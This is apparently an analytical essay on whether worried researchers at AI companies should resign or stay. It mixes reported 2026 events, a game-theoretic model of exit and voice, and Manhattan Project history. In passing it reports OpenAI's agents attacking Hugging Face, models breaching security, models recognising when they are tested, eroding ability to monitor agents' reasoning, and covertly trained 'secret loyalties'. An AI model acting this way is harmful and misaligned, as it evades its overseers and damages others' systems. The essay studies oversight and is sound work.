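On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. He committed Anthropic to the first step unilaterally. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators.

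The order of events over the whole summer makes it much less likely that Coxon's posts prompted the essay, even though the essay came only four days after them.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June | Anthropic calls for an option to slow or pause frontier development |
| July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face, and Anthropic discloses breaches by its own models |
| 28 July | Staff publish "Pacing the Frontier" |
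| August | OpenAI and Anthropic have paused some training or testing after the incidents |
| 6 September | Pachocki calls for caution |
| 8 September | Coxon resigns |
| 12 September | Amodei publishes his essay |

Amodei had publicly endorsed much of the argument six weeks before Coxon left. Mint's *Anthropic researcher quits over industry’s rush to build self-improving AI* noted that he and other Anthropic leaders had repeatedly urged the industry to slow down. OpenAI's Pachocki wrote two days before Coxon's posts that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

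The essay's new element was the commitment to evaluators, which the security incidents explain better than Coxon's posts do. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate, and METR's researchers revealed how large the attack had been. Reporters quoted accusations and warnings from Coxon's posts but no request for outside evaluators.

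Sharma and Coxon both resigned from Anthropic, seven months apart, with a warning that the world was in danger, but only Coxon's warning became national news. To explain the difference, Understanding AI points to the steady run of stories since early summer about companies struggling to control their agents. Coxon also wrote more bluntly than Sharma, who planned to study poetry, so the news stories may not explain the whole difference. Yet William Saunders was also blunt when he told a Senate committee in 2024 that he had lost faith in OpenAI to make responsible decisions about AGI, and the public took far less notice.

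Coxon probably affected when Amodei published and how many people paid attention. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that public interest in AI risk surged after Coxon's post and rose further as chief executives called for a slowdown. A company preparing to sell shares to the public could hardly ignore 170 million views. There is no good evidence that Coxon changed what Amodei thought, though Amodei could help settle this by saying when he began writing.

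### What the companies agreed to

The companies have partly kept their promise to admit outside evaluators. On 9 October OpenAI said it was still finalising contracts with them. In November the blogger Zvi referred in *AI #195* to OpenAI's new "somewhat embedded evaluators", which suggests that the company had begun to admit them but had not given them full access. The promise may prove valuable because outsiders who can see training runs can learn that something is wrong without an employee having to resign.

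Anthropic also partly retreated over a draft federal law it had been circulating privately. Rob Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, explains that under the draft, only the Commerce Secretary could have sought an order to halt the training of a model. The Secretary would have had to go to one court in Washington and prove an imminent risk, and each order would have lapsed after 45 days. The draft would also have barred states from requiring companies to publish safety plans or report incidents. After heavy criticism online, Anthropic said it would rewrite the part about the states. Wiblin expects that states would still be unable to halt training.

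Most of this criticism seems to have come from outside Anthropic. Wiblin complains that the company promoted the draft in a way that made it hard for insiders to object, and he urges its staff to speak up now. He argues for protest more generally because companies worry that their staff will come to see them as "the bad guys", which would make it harder to hire and keep talented people. If he is right, staff need to know what their employer is lobbying for before they can use that influence.

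The companies have agreed in principle with critics who want a slower pace, but they have carried on. Some leaders said they would slow down voluntarily, especially if their rivals did. But according to Nolan, OpenAI told reporters on the day Coxon resigned that it had begun training a model on 28 August that was significantly more powerful than Astra. By the time Anthropic went public in November, it had released Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra. The companies have not visibly met any staff demand for a slower pace, apart from the temporary pauses after the security incidents.

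OpenAI did not accept Robinson's criticism either, replying that it already kept its models within what it could safely manage. Congress did not act quickly. The House of Representatives began a seven-week recess soon after Coxon's posts, and Understanding AI wrote that any AI law was unlikely to pass before the new year.

### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

On 8 October three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, announced that OpenAI had fired them the week before. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job", he added in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

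Korbak believed the real reason for his firing was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety groups and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. The three researchers wrote to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies and asked the company to preserve its ability to monitor its models and to keep its promise about outside evaluators (Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

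OpenAI responded the next day that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information. It said an investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what their letter described, but did not say what the breach was. In the full statement, reprinted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company also said that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and that it agreed the whole industry should commit to keeping models monitorable. According to Wiblin, the Wall Street Journal has since suggested that the firings resulted from a leak investigation.

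Each side has a reason to promote its own version, and nobody outside can yet check either. A company may properly dismiss people who leak its secrets, but the remaining staff have to decide whether to speak without knowing which actions got the three researchers dismissed. A cautious employee might well decide it is safer to avoid METR altogether. In Gehlbach's model, managers usually gain by raising w, the cost of organising, because staff who don't organise have to accept whatever they are offered. The dismissals could raise w at OpenAI even if they were justified. OpenAI could limit the damage by telling its staff which rule the researchers had broken.

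Staff who object from inside can offer current information and keep pressing after the first refusal, but they can lose their access in an afternoon, as Korbak did when a guard took his badge. People who resign give up that access, and their knowledge soon goes out of date. Robinson could describe 12 launches in detail, but he can't report on the next one unless someone inside tells him about it.

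### Can anyone check these warnings?

Critics call warnings of extinction unscientific because nobody can verify or disprove them. The critics are largely right about the probabilities. If humanity survives the next decade, that will neither confirm nor refute Hubinger's estimate of more than 10%. Geoffrey Irving, a former OpenAI and DeepMind researcher who is now chief scientist at Resolution, gave a figure of about 50% in October. Both men presented their figures as personal beliefs rather than measurements.

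Hubinger's figure was not new, either. In a 2022 survey, the typical machine learning researcher gave a 10% chance that losing control of advanced AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. Because many researchers elsewhere thought the same before Anthropic had released a product, his estimate is harder to dismiss as the company's marketing, but it also adds little to what outsiders already knew. Journalists have sometimes treated it as more official than it was. Financial Express, for example, attributed it to Anthropic, although Hubinger gave it as his own view.

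Other parts of the warnings are easier to check. Outside evaluators can test Coxon's claim that models recognise when they are being tested. If Hubinger is wrong that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence, the company could publish one. A departing employee who wants sceptics to listen would do better to start with claims like these than with a predicted date for catastrophe.

Some sceptics think the warnings help the companies, because saying that a product could end the world makes it sound very powerful. Coxon denied that his warning was a "marketing stunt" and pointed out that he had left before any of his Anthropic shares vested, though he still owned shares in OpenAI. His denial is believable, but a company can still profit from a sincere warning. While seeking a valuation of about $2 trillion, Anthropic devoted 94 of the 335 pages in its prospectus to risks, including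 the risk that AI could threaten humanity's existence. Lawyers include such passages to protect a company from lawsuits, so their length is weak evidence of marketing, but the company was clearly still willing to sell shares while giving these warnings.

Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman, objects that technology companies have often said one thing in public and paid lobbyists to push for the opposite. He cites OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals in Massachusetts and other states to require outside audits. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, replied that the company was working on safeguards that governments did not yet require, such as a formal policy for reporting serious incidents. If OpenAI accepts outside evaluators by choice but opposes laws that require them, it can dismiss the evaluators once the public loses interest.

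## Should a worried employee leave or stay?

After he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, Jacob Coxon asked researchers at AI companies whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or "take this moment to call for different conditions". Fortune (2026) took this as a call to follow his lead, though a researcher could call for different conditions without resigning. People who share Coxon's fears have argued for years about whether leaving or staying would do more good.

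### The case for leaving

Remmelt Ellen, who wants society to restrict AI companies, thinks even their safety researchers do harm on balance. In *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research*, Ellen argues that methods for inspecting and controlling a model also make the model easier to sell, and that a researcher who finds a dangerous capability may give colleagues the idea of building it. Managers can also order safety staff to do commercial work and dismiss them if they refuse. Ellen doubts that safety research can catch up with engineers who keep making models more complex. If it can't, the work would do harm without any benefit.

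Critics of safety work often cite reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Its developers presented it as a contribution to safety, but it also made language models much more useful, and critics say it sped up the race. An OpenAI researcher replied that employees can turn such work down, and that they had often had the chance to improve the technique and never taken it. Others think safety work can't be separated so neatly from capabilities work. They argue that researchers will learn to control powerful systems only by working closely with them, so a person who refuses to advance capabilities at all will have little effect on safety. They agree with Ellen that safety and capabilities overlap but draw the opposite conclusion.

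Safety staff also lend the company credibility. Ellen argues that looking serious about safety helps a company recruit idealistic researchers, lobby politicians and win customers, and would rather it hired less talented people whom outsiders trust less. The problem is worse if staff can't speak freely. A Google DeepMind safety researcher has said that someone who called the race insane on a podcast would probably lose permission to give interviews, and thought this normal for a large company. A critic answered that researchers who share only their hopes in public mislead listeners into thinking scientists have things under control. If the job requires silence, the critic would prefer them to quit and say why. Companies seem to differ in how freely staff can speak, since Evan Hubinger publicly put the risk of extinction above 10% while working at Anthropic.

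Working at a company may also bias a person's judgement of it. Saunders, in *Principles for the AGI Race*, argues that people who have spent a lot of time building something and making it safe can't be trusted to think critically about its dangers. That includes people like him, since he worked on safety at OpenAI for three years. Ellen blames long hours among colleagues on the same pay, but offers little evidence beyond a safety researcher who agreed to read an outline and never found the time. The pay itself is probably a better reason for suspicion. Brookings' *Researchers United*, written by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, puts the packages of standout researchers at $5 million or more a year, which very likely has some effect on what they believe. People who quit can also deceive themselves about why they left, because safety is a more flattering reason than a poor performance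 review.

### The case for staying

In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Buck Shlegeris, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research, imagines a company that claims to take the risks of AI seriously but doesn't, and has ten employees who take them very seriously. "Ten is much better than zero", he writes, because ten thoughtful people could substantially reduce the risk the company poses. He usually advises worried staff not to leave a company with very few safety staff. He makes an exception for Anthropic, which has so many that one more adds much less.

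Several people who replied to Shlegeris thought he overestimated what such a group could do. One objected that almost any useful precaution makes somebody else's work harder, and that ten people with little political capital can't make colleagues put up with that. Shlegeris sometimes imagines the group getting 3% of the company's computing power. The same critic thought 0.3% more likely, and doubted that ten safety researchers picked at random would accomplish much. The company might also keep them from learning what other teams were doing.

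Saunders describes a case in which a handful of people did change a decision. The first draft of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework did not say whether the company would release a model it had rated Critical, the level at which a model could endanger all of humanity. A senior executive implied that the company might want to release one. Saunders and several others argued for a commitment not to release High or Critical models unless the company first reduced the risk, and OpenAI made that commitment. The chief executive kept the final say over whether a model was safe enough, and Saunders felt that managers ignored his other proposals. But OpenAI was still using the framework in August 2026, when it judged that Astra might have reached the Critical level.

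Worried employees who stay are also there when something goes wrong. Tomek Korbak, for example, was still at OpenAI to help METR investigate the attack on Hugging Face. If everyone with his concerns had left in 2024, METR might have had to rely on somebody less willing to help. One of Ellen's critics similarly argues that whistleblowers will matter most when a company is close to building something that could disempower humanity. Ellen replied that by then the companies would be too powerful for a warning to restrain them. Korbak's case supports both views, since he was there to help with the investigation but OpenAI dismissed him within three months of the attack.

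Another of Ellen's critics suggests that worried people should consider jobs building the models. Colleagues expect a safety researcher to worry, so they may take an engineer's fears more seriously, and the engineer may see more of what the company is developing. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, thinks that jobs outside safety at these companies are the best step for some of its readers, though it tells them to take "an enormous amount of care". But an engineer does good this way only if the benefit of their warnings outweighs the harm from their daily work making the models more powerful.

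### Who replaces the people who quit?

The usual argument for staying is that somebody else will take the job, and will probably care less about safety. In one online debate, a commenter wrote that if shaming AI researchers made only some of the worried ones quit, the field would slow by 1% and lose 10% of its awareness of the risks. These figures are only an illustration. For example, if 100 of a company's 1,000 researchers are worried and ten of those leave, the company loses 1% of its researchers and 10% of its worried ones.

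The two percentages measure different things, so comparing them requires assumptions about risk. Suppose that the 100 worried researchers together lower the chance of a catastrophe by 2 percentage points, and that each contributes equally. Losing ten of them then raises the chance by 0.2 points. Suppose also that slowing the company by 1%, or about eleven days over three years, lowers the chance by 0.05 points. All these numbers are invented, and the table shows how the result depends on them.

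| What happens when ten worried researchers leave | Change in risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| They leave quietly and nobody replaces them | +0.15 |
| The company replaces all ten, and one of the ten replacements is worried | +0.18 |
| The company replaces all ten with equally worried people | 0 |
| Nobody replaces them, but worried staff had only a tenth of the assumed influence | −0.03 |
| They are so hard to replace that the company slows by 5% | −0.05 |
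| They leave publicly, with a one in ten chance of winning a rule that cuts risk by 2 points | −0.05 |

Replacing the leavers therefore makes resignation look worse if the newcomers are typical of the company, because the company recovers its speed but very little of its caution. The Brookings article says that others take the place of people who resign, "often with similar ideas". If so, a quiet resignation makes hardly any difference. But the article also mentions an estimate that perhaps 100 people in the world know how to build a state-of-the-art model. That number has since grown, but a company can't quickly replace someone with that knowledge.

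In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) writes that he thought Google would not care if 100 random research engineers quit, but might listen if ten people who were hard to replace, or even one, were ready to leave. He approached Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who suggested that he email three chief executives within the company. None of them replied. Dean agreed to lunch and later publicly backed Anthropic in its lawsuit against the Pentagon, but Turner doesn't think Dean used his influence to stop Google's own military deal. Turner's plan needed at least one person with that much leverage to threaten to leave, and such people may have little wish to do so.

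Publicity can also reverse the result, but few resignations get much of it. Shlegeris has spoken to many people who left AI companies over insufficient caution, and says most of them have not directly criticised their old employers. A participant in the same discussion counted about six who had publicly criticised OpenAI's attitude to risk as they left. Daniel Kokotajlo was one of the most effective, and helped force OpenAI to change its exit contracts. But even he did not win a rule that would count in the last row of the table, and neither has Coxon so far, despite having a much larger audience.

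The commenter was estimating the loss to the whole field, which would be smaller if the leavers moved to another AI company. When Jan Leike moved to Anthropic, OpenAI lost a cautious employee even though the field did not. An employee who joins a competitor also speeds up that competitor's work. An April Fools' post, *It's time for safety conscious researchers to leave Anthropic*, mocked this pattern by urging Anthropic's worried staff to found yet another safer company, with a nonprofit board that could dismiss the chief executive.

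The selection argument is strongest for a safety researcher who still has some influence and would leave quietly. Saunders reports that many or all of the people who spoke up with him about Critical models had left OpenAI by the time he wrote, which is close to what the commenter feared. But they may have left because managers had stopped listening, in which case they gave up less influence by leaving than their number suggests. An employee who can't name a decision they have changed in the past year has a much weaker reason to stay.

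### A harm that follows you out

Hirschman gave a further reason for staying. Some organisations produce what he called public evils, which harm people whether or not they belong. A customer can escape a bad product by no longer buying it, but an official who resigns because a government is drifting towards war will still have to live through the war. Similarly, a researcher who thinks their company might kill everyone is no safer after resigning. Such a person may reasonably stay to prevent the worst, especially if the organisation would deteriorate without them.

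An employee who leaves can keep objecting from outside. Hirschman recognised that when nobody can escape the harm, people are choosing between using their voice inside the organisation and using it outside. Which works better depends on whether anyone inside still listens and how much a former employee can say in public.

Hirschman also saw that people could use this reasoning to excuse staying forever. The more dangerous an organisation becomes, the more it seems to need its remaining sensible members, so every bad decision becomes another reason to stay. He saw some value in officials too timid to resign from a government capable of enormous harm, since they would still be inside when a crisis came. But he thought there was likely to be too much of this timidity.

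His example was the American officials who privately doubted the Vietnam War but stayed in their jobs. He drew on *How Could Vietnam Happen* (1968) by James Thomson, an East Asia specialist who worked at the State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966. Thomson describes an "effectiveness" trap, in which officials kept quiet on one issue to have influence on the next, and told themselves that by staying they might prevent a few bad things. Even men whose wealth and place in history were secure kept silent for fear of losing their connection with power.

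Those who did object became part of the routine. George Ball, the undersecretary of state, was encouraged to act as the in-house devil's advocate. His colleagues occasionally asked him to make the case against escalation, felt they had given it a fair hearing, and then escalated. President Johnson is said to have greeted another doubter, Bill Moyers, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Hirschman thought that dissenters of this kind lost their power by giving up the threat to resign, since everyone knew what they would say and that they would stay on the team.

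Officials also used doubters to reassure the public. A colleague Thomson admired, who had serious doubts about the war, spent three-quarters of his working days on public relations, answering critics and meeting worried visitors. Thomson had to prepare a White House pamphlet called *Why Vietnam*, and tried hard but failed to get a question mark added to the title. His account is very close to Ellen's complaint about safety staff, except that he saw the practice from the inside.

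Thomson concedes that things might have got worse faster if Ball had kept silent or left earlier. We can't know what would have happened without him, so the episode doesn't prove that the doubters should have resigned, but it does show that they could feel useful for years while the policy they opposed kept expanding. Thomson thought American officials were especially reluctant to resign because, unlike British ministers, they had no seat in parliament to go back to. AI researchers usually have somewhere to go, so the pressure to stay should be weaker for them, though many of the best jobs are at companies doing the same work.

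### Conditions written in advance

Saunders suggests that organisations in a race write down the conditions under which they would stop, such as having a large enough lead. He does not apply this to resigning, but an employee could. For example, a researcher might write that they will leave if the company releases a model without the safeguards its own framework requires, or if managers twice shorten a safety test after seeing a bad result. The researcher would then have set the standard before another year of pay and friendships could change it. A friend outside the company could keep a copy and ask about it every six months.

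A vague condition such as "I will leave if the company becomes reckless" would not help much, because it allows the same gradual excuses as having no condition. In 2018 Dean signed a pledge never to support the development or use of killer robots, and Turner criticises him for staying at Google after it signed a deal that Turner says does not restrict such robots. As Turner describes it, the pledge was about what Dean would support, and a signatory could read it as leaving open when to resign.

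A precise condition for leaving has its own problems. The company may hide the event that would trigger it, so an employee should probably treat being denied information as a reason to leave. Saunders lists this among his warning signs, along with being isolated from power and seeing bad decisions go uncorrected. He thinks leaving is then the safest default, though he admits it is difficult to know what is right. The condition might also be met during an emergency, when the employee's knowledge is most useful, so the condition could allow a short fixed delay. An employee can also rewrite their own rule, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause.

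Written conditions for leaving therefore address only part of Hirschman's warning. They make it harder to stay out of habit, because an employee who stays after the line is crossed has to admit to breaking a promise, though the employee still has to decide where to draw the line. If the employer knows about the condition, it becomes an exit threat, which gives the employee some of the power that Ball lost. But the threat will change the employer's mind only if losing that employee would hurt the employer.

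*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race* proposes a condition that depends on colleagues instead of the employer. Each signatory would stop work on advancing AI for at least K months if at least N employees from each frontier developer signed. Nobody would have to stop alone, and no company would lose its researchers while a competitor carried on with a full staff. An Anthropic employee who works on capabilities has said that they would probably quit if large fractions of staff at other companies felt the same way, but doesn't believe enough people elsewhere would join in. Staff at the least cautious company could also block the plan by not signing.

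### What it costs to leave

Lost shares are often the biggest cost of leaving. Employers usually hand shares over in stages, known as vesting, and a leaver loses whatever has not yet vested. Someone with $4 million in shares vesting evenly over four years would give up $3 million by resigning after one. Many technology companies also grant new shares as the old ones vest, so leaving may be expensive at any time. Coxon reportedly left Anthropic about two months before his first shares there would have vested. OpenAI no longer threatens the vested shares of leavers who criticise it, but unvested shares still give staff a strong reason to stay.

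In a discussion of *What if AI safety employees unionised*, one person struggled to imagine a large fraction of staff giving up their unvested stock options. Another pointed out that employees who resign also lose all their bargaining power with the employer, and compared resigning to using a nuclear bomb. Losing that power matters most for someone acting alone, since the OpenAI staff who threatened together to leave in 2023 got what they wanted and kept their jobs and shares.

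Some contracts also restrict where a leaver can work. In Britain, Google DeepMind has reportedly held some researchers to non-compete clauses of six to twelve months. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, generally does not enforce such clauses. The field moves so fast that much of what a researcher knows about the newest models will be out of date after a year away. In the game described earlier, a non-compete clause therefore reduces both R, the harm that leavers do to their old employer by joining a rival, and the value of leaving to the researcher. But it does not in itself stop anyone from resigning and explaining why.

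Foreign staff may have little time to find another job. A worker on an American H-1B visa, which requires a sponsoring employer, generally has up to 60 days after their employment ends to find a new sponsor, get another immigration status or leave the country. They can reduce this risk by securing an offer from another AI company before they quit, but publicly attacking their old employer could jeopardize that offer. Workers in this position therefore have a reason to stay or to leave quietly.

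A leaver may also get a reputation as someone who can't be trusted with confidential work. This has not ruined the best-known critics; Leike, for example, moved straight to a competitor. Less prominent researchers have less protection. Leaving can also harm colleagues who stay. Saunders first planned to go mostly quietly, to avoid causing problems for people who still thought it worth staying, but OpenAI's exit agreement finally broke his trust. Someone replying to Shlegeris warned that a company might decide that people with these worries always cause trouble and stop hiring them. It would then lose its cautious staff through ordinary turnover, even if nobody else resigned in protest.

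## What force does leaving have when there is no rival to join?

When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in 2024, he could join Anthropic and continue much the same research. Suppose instead that one developer had become dominant but AI systems had not yet replaced its researchers. The developer would still need them, but they would have no rival to join.

### The game without a rival

In the baseline example of the game described earlier, the employer gave way because the value of keeping its staff (L = 0.7) plus the harm they could do by joining a rival (R = 0.6) exceeded the 1 it had taken from them. Without a rival, R is 0 and the total falls from 1.3 to 0.7, so the employer ignores its staff.

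Staff who foresee this will leave without objecting, because leaving at once is worth 0.3 to them and objecting first is worth only 0.1. The employer then never hears why they left. Convincing the employer that they really would leave would not help either. An employer who is unsure gives way only when it puts the chance of their leaving above 1/(L + R), which is now 1/0.7, or about 1.43, and a probability cannot exceed 1.

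The rival also provided much of the outside option. A frontier researcher can earn a good living elsewhere in software, but probably not with the same computing power or on problems as interesting. Suppose the value of that option, E, falls from 0.3 to −0.2, while objecting still lowers their payoff by 0.2. If the employer ignored their objection, these staff would stay, because staying would give them −0.2 and leaving −0.4. The employer therefore doesn't believe their threat to leave.

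| Case | What ignored staff would do | Employer's payoff from ignoring them | Employer's payoff from giving way | What staff do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rival to join (E = 0.3, R = 0.6) | Leave | 0.4 | 0.7 | Object and win |
| No rival, but a good alternative (E = 0.3, R = 0) | Leave | 1 | 0.7 | Leave at once |
| No rival and no good alternative (E = −0.2, R = 0) | Stay | 1.7 | 0.7 | Stay silent |

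In the last case, even indispensable staff would lose. If L were 2, the employer would get 3 by ignoring them, since they would stay anyway, and 2 by giving way. Staff with a good alternative and an L of 2 would still win, because the employer would lose more if they left than it had taken.

E won't fall below zero for everybody, because some employees have enough money to retire and others would take almost any job over one they thought was wrong. L could rise or fall. It might fall because a dominant project could wait while it trained replacements, chosen from everyone who wanted to work at the frontier, whereas a company with a competitor six months behind can't easily spare a team for three months. But if each month of research had become far more valuable, L might rise above 1.

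Without a rival to join, staff who oppose caution would also have less leverage. In the earlier example, leaders had to value a pause at more than 1.3 to go ahead with it, because their capabilities researchers might leave for a competitor. With R at 0, they need to value it at only 0.7. Leaders also couldn't argue that a competitor would carry on if they paused. Anthropic's revised policy allows it to keep going when it lacks a significant lead, but a dominant project would have one. The leaders of such a project would be freer to stop than any leaders are now, though their staff would have less power to make them do so.

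### Fewer people to check a leaver's story

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, Forethought, 2024) discusses a closely related case, in which Western AGI development is merged into a single project. Chinese developers would continue, so the merged project would be dominant only if it were far ahead of them. But few American researchers could credibly threaten to take their knowledge to a Chinese company, and one who tried might go to prison. The existence of Chinese rivals would therefore give most staff little extra leverage when they threatened to leave.

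Competitors employ people who understand frontier models and who gain by exposing one another's failings. Hadshar and Davidson expect a single project to face fewer outsiders with both the expertise and the motive to expose malpractice. They worry particularly about secret loyalties, in which someone covertly trains an AI system to serve a few people's interests. Suppose an engineer resigns because she believes colleagues have done this. Today, a reporter could ask researchers at another developer whether her account made technical sense. With only one project, nearly everyone with current experience would work for the organisation she was accusing.

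Competition gives companies reasons to publish safety research and build safer products, at least where customers can tell the difference. With a single project, staff would also have no competitor's policy to cite when asking for a similar one.

The project would probably also have a closer tie to the US government. Forethought expects officials, including the President, to work more closely with one project than with each of several, because their time is limited. The project would gain government resources, and each side would become less independent of the other. A worried employee might then find that the official investigating her complaint had helped set the project's goals.

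Hadshar and Davidson do see benefits in having one project. Western companies would no longer race each other, so the project could spend more time on safety. Pooling computing power might increase the lead over China and leave time to pause between human-level and superintelligent AI. The government could help protect the project from theft. But teams within it might still race each other, and China might speed up or try harder to steal the models. A government that had merged its companies to beat China might find it politically difficult to stop.

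They call it "very unclear" whether merging would be good or bad, but their best guess is that it would be bad on balance because it would concentrate so much power. They think the number of projects matters less than how a single project is designed or how several are regulated. They also put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%. Someone who puts it at about 50%, as Geoffrey Irving does, could accept everything they say about power and still want a single project if it would greatly reduce racing.

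A single project could adopt checks and balances and sell access to its models through many companies. Hadshar and Davidson think such measures would be easier to reverse than competition, since they would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival". Any promise to protect staff who speak out would also be a matter of policy. OpenAI withdrew its harshest exit terms in 2024, when it had valuable staff to keep and competitors were eager to hire them. A dominant project would have less to lose by bringing such terms back.

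### Would staff with nowhere to go object more?

Hirschman did not expect people with no alternative to stay silent. He thought a political party's committed supporters would gain influence because they would never vote for the other side, which gives them the strongest reason to fight within the party. One theory of elections holds instead that party leaders can take these supporters for granted, so two competing parties will both drift towards the centre. By Hirschman's reasoning, a monopoly could strengthen voice, because a researcher who would now move to a competitor would have to stay and argue.

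This explains well why captive members object, but their objections may still be ignored. Committed party supporters can refuse to canvass or donate, and can often vote on who leads the party. Employees rarely get to vote on who leads their company, so captive staff need something else to withhold.

Hirschman also saw that a monopoly might prefer its critics to leave. A "lazy monopoly" can survive without improving, so its most demanding customers are mainly a nuisance. Washington Monthly quotes his remark that the people in charge may have "an interest in creating some limited opportunities for exit" for critics whose voice would be uncomfortable. An AI company could create such an exit by offering a persistent critic a generous severance package or funding for a university post.

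The lazy monopoly probably fits a dominant AI project better, even though the project's staff might be working very hard. They would have no other frontier developer to join, but they could still move to a university or another industry, and many could afford to stop working. The project could let its ten most persistent critics leave on good terms without worrying that a rival would hire them.

Staff who fear that AI could kill everyone resemble Hirschman's captive members, since resigning would not make them any safer. Some would therefore stay and object more forcefully than they do now. I expect a dominant project would have fewer but more determined critics, and would find it easier to ignore them.

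### Staying but refusing to work

Staff can also stay and refuse a particular task, or all work, until the employer changes course. The game counts this as leaving, but the difference matters when there is no rival to join. Someone who refuses keeps their job until the employer dismisses them, and can resume work as soon as the employer concedes.

Suppose the staff with no good alternative are a large enough group that L = 1.5. The employer won't believe a threat to leave, because they would be worse off outside. But if they stay and stop working, the employer has already lost their work. It can dismiss them and keep the 1 it took, or give way and get 1.5. It does better to give way if it thinks they can hold out. They might not, because dismissal would hurt them as much as resigning would, and each side may wait for the other to weaken. If L were only 0.7, the employer would dismiss them.

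Refusing can therefore work for people whose threat to leave nobody would believe, but only if the project badly needs them. It is also more likely to stop the work when there is no rival. If the staff of a dominant project refuse to train a model, nobody else can train it for some time, whereas if several companies are competing, another may train it anyway.

Before the Second World War, Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction, wanted scientists to agree not to help turn chain reactions into weapons, according to Lord Cherwell, who had employed him at Oxford (Gene Dannen, *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945*). But scientists in Britain and America could not count on German scientists to refuse as well. In 1939 Szilard drafted the letter, signed by Albert Einstein, that urged the United States to start work on the bomb.

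### Rotblat leaves the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project is the nearest historical case of a project that lost its rival while it still needed its staff. Many of its scientists had joined because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first, but by the end of 1944 it was clear that Germany would not.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team, had been at Los Alamos since January 1944. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls a dinner that March at which General Leslie Groves, the project's commander, said its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then allies. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*, Rotblat decided to leave in October, when the head of the British team told him that intelligence showed the Germans were not working on a bomb.

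Rotblat asked only for permission to go home. Intelligence officers, who had to approve his release, accused him in a thick dossier of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. He showed that the details were false, and their chief conceded that the dossier was worthless but still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve, and the official explanation was that he was worried about his wife in Poland.

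Rotblat's departure had no visible effect on the Manhattan Project. Colleagues who might have agreed with him never heard his reasons, so his exit could not encourage them to object. East Germans who fled in 1989 could go to a rival state, but Rotblat went to Britain, a partner in the project. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, describes him as the only scientist to leave on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail to build a bomb.

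Rotblat later asked why others had stayed. The most common reason he heard was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some colleagues thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. He thought most of the scientists had no moral scruples about the work. He wrote this account forty years later, but if he is right, a rival employer would have made little difference to most of them, because only those who feared for their careers stayed for lack of a good alternative.

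### The Franck Report and the Szilard petition

Scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory tried voice in June 1945. In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) asked the government to demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, before representatives of the United Nations, instead of using it on Japan without warning. They hoped this would help countries reach an agreement to control nuclear weapons, and warned that others might overcome the American head start in three or four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later, in 1949.

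James Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. An aide to Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, falsely told him that Stimson was away, so Franck left it with an assistant. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017) says it is uncertain whether Stimson ever saw it. A government committee had already recommended using the bomb without warning. Eugene Rabinowitch, who drafted most of the report, remembered feeling surrounded by "a kind of soundproof wall".

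But a panel of four other scientists, including Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, did answer the report. They saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* adds that the panel thought no technical demonstration would persuade Japan to surrender. Franck's committee may have failed because influential colleagues disagreed with it, and greater leverage might not have helped.

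The next attempt was more moderate. In *A Petition to the President of the United States*, Szilard (1945) and 69 co-signers asked President Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published its surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Even then, they wanted him to weigh the moral responsibilities himself. Another 67 people signed at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, before the military stopped the petition from circulating there. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer talked Edward Teller out of collecting signatures.

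Groves insisted that the petition go through official channels. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), it passed from Szilard through two other officials to Groves, who did not send it to Stimson's office until August. An assistant there filed it as secret, and neither Stimson nor Truman saw it before the United States bombed Hiroshima. Saunders likes to think he would have resigned with Rotblat or signed the petition. He says the petition went through the politician James Byrnes instead. The museum says that Byrnes had refused to pass on an earlier memorandum. In both accounts, the petition never reached the president.

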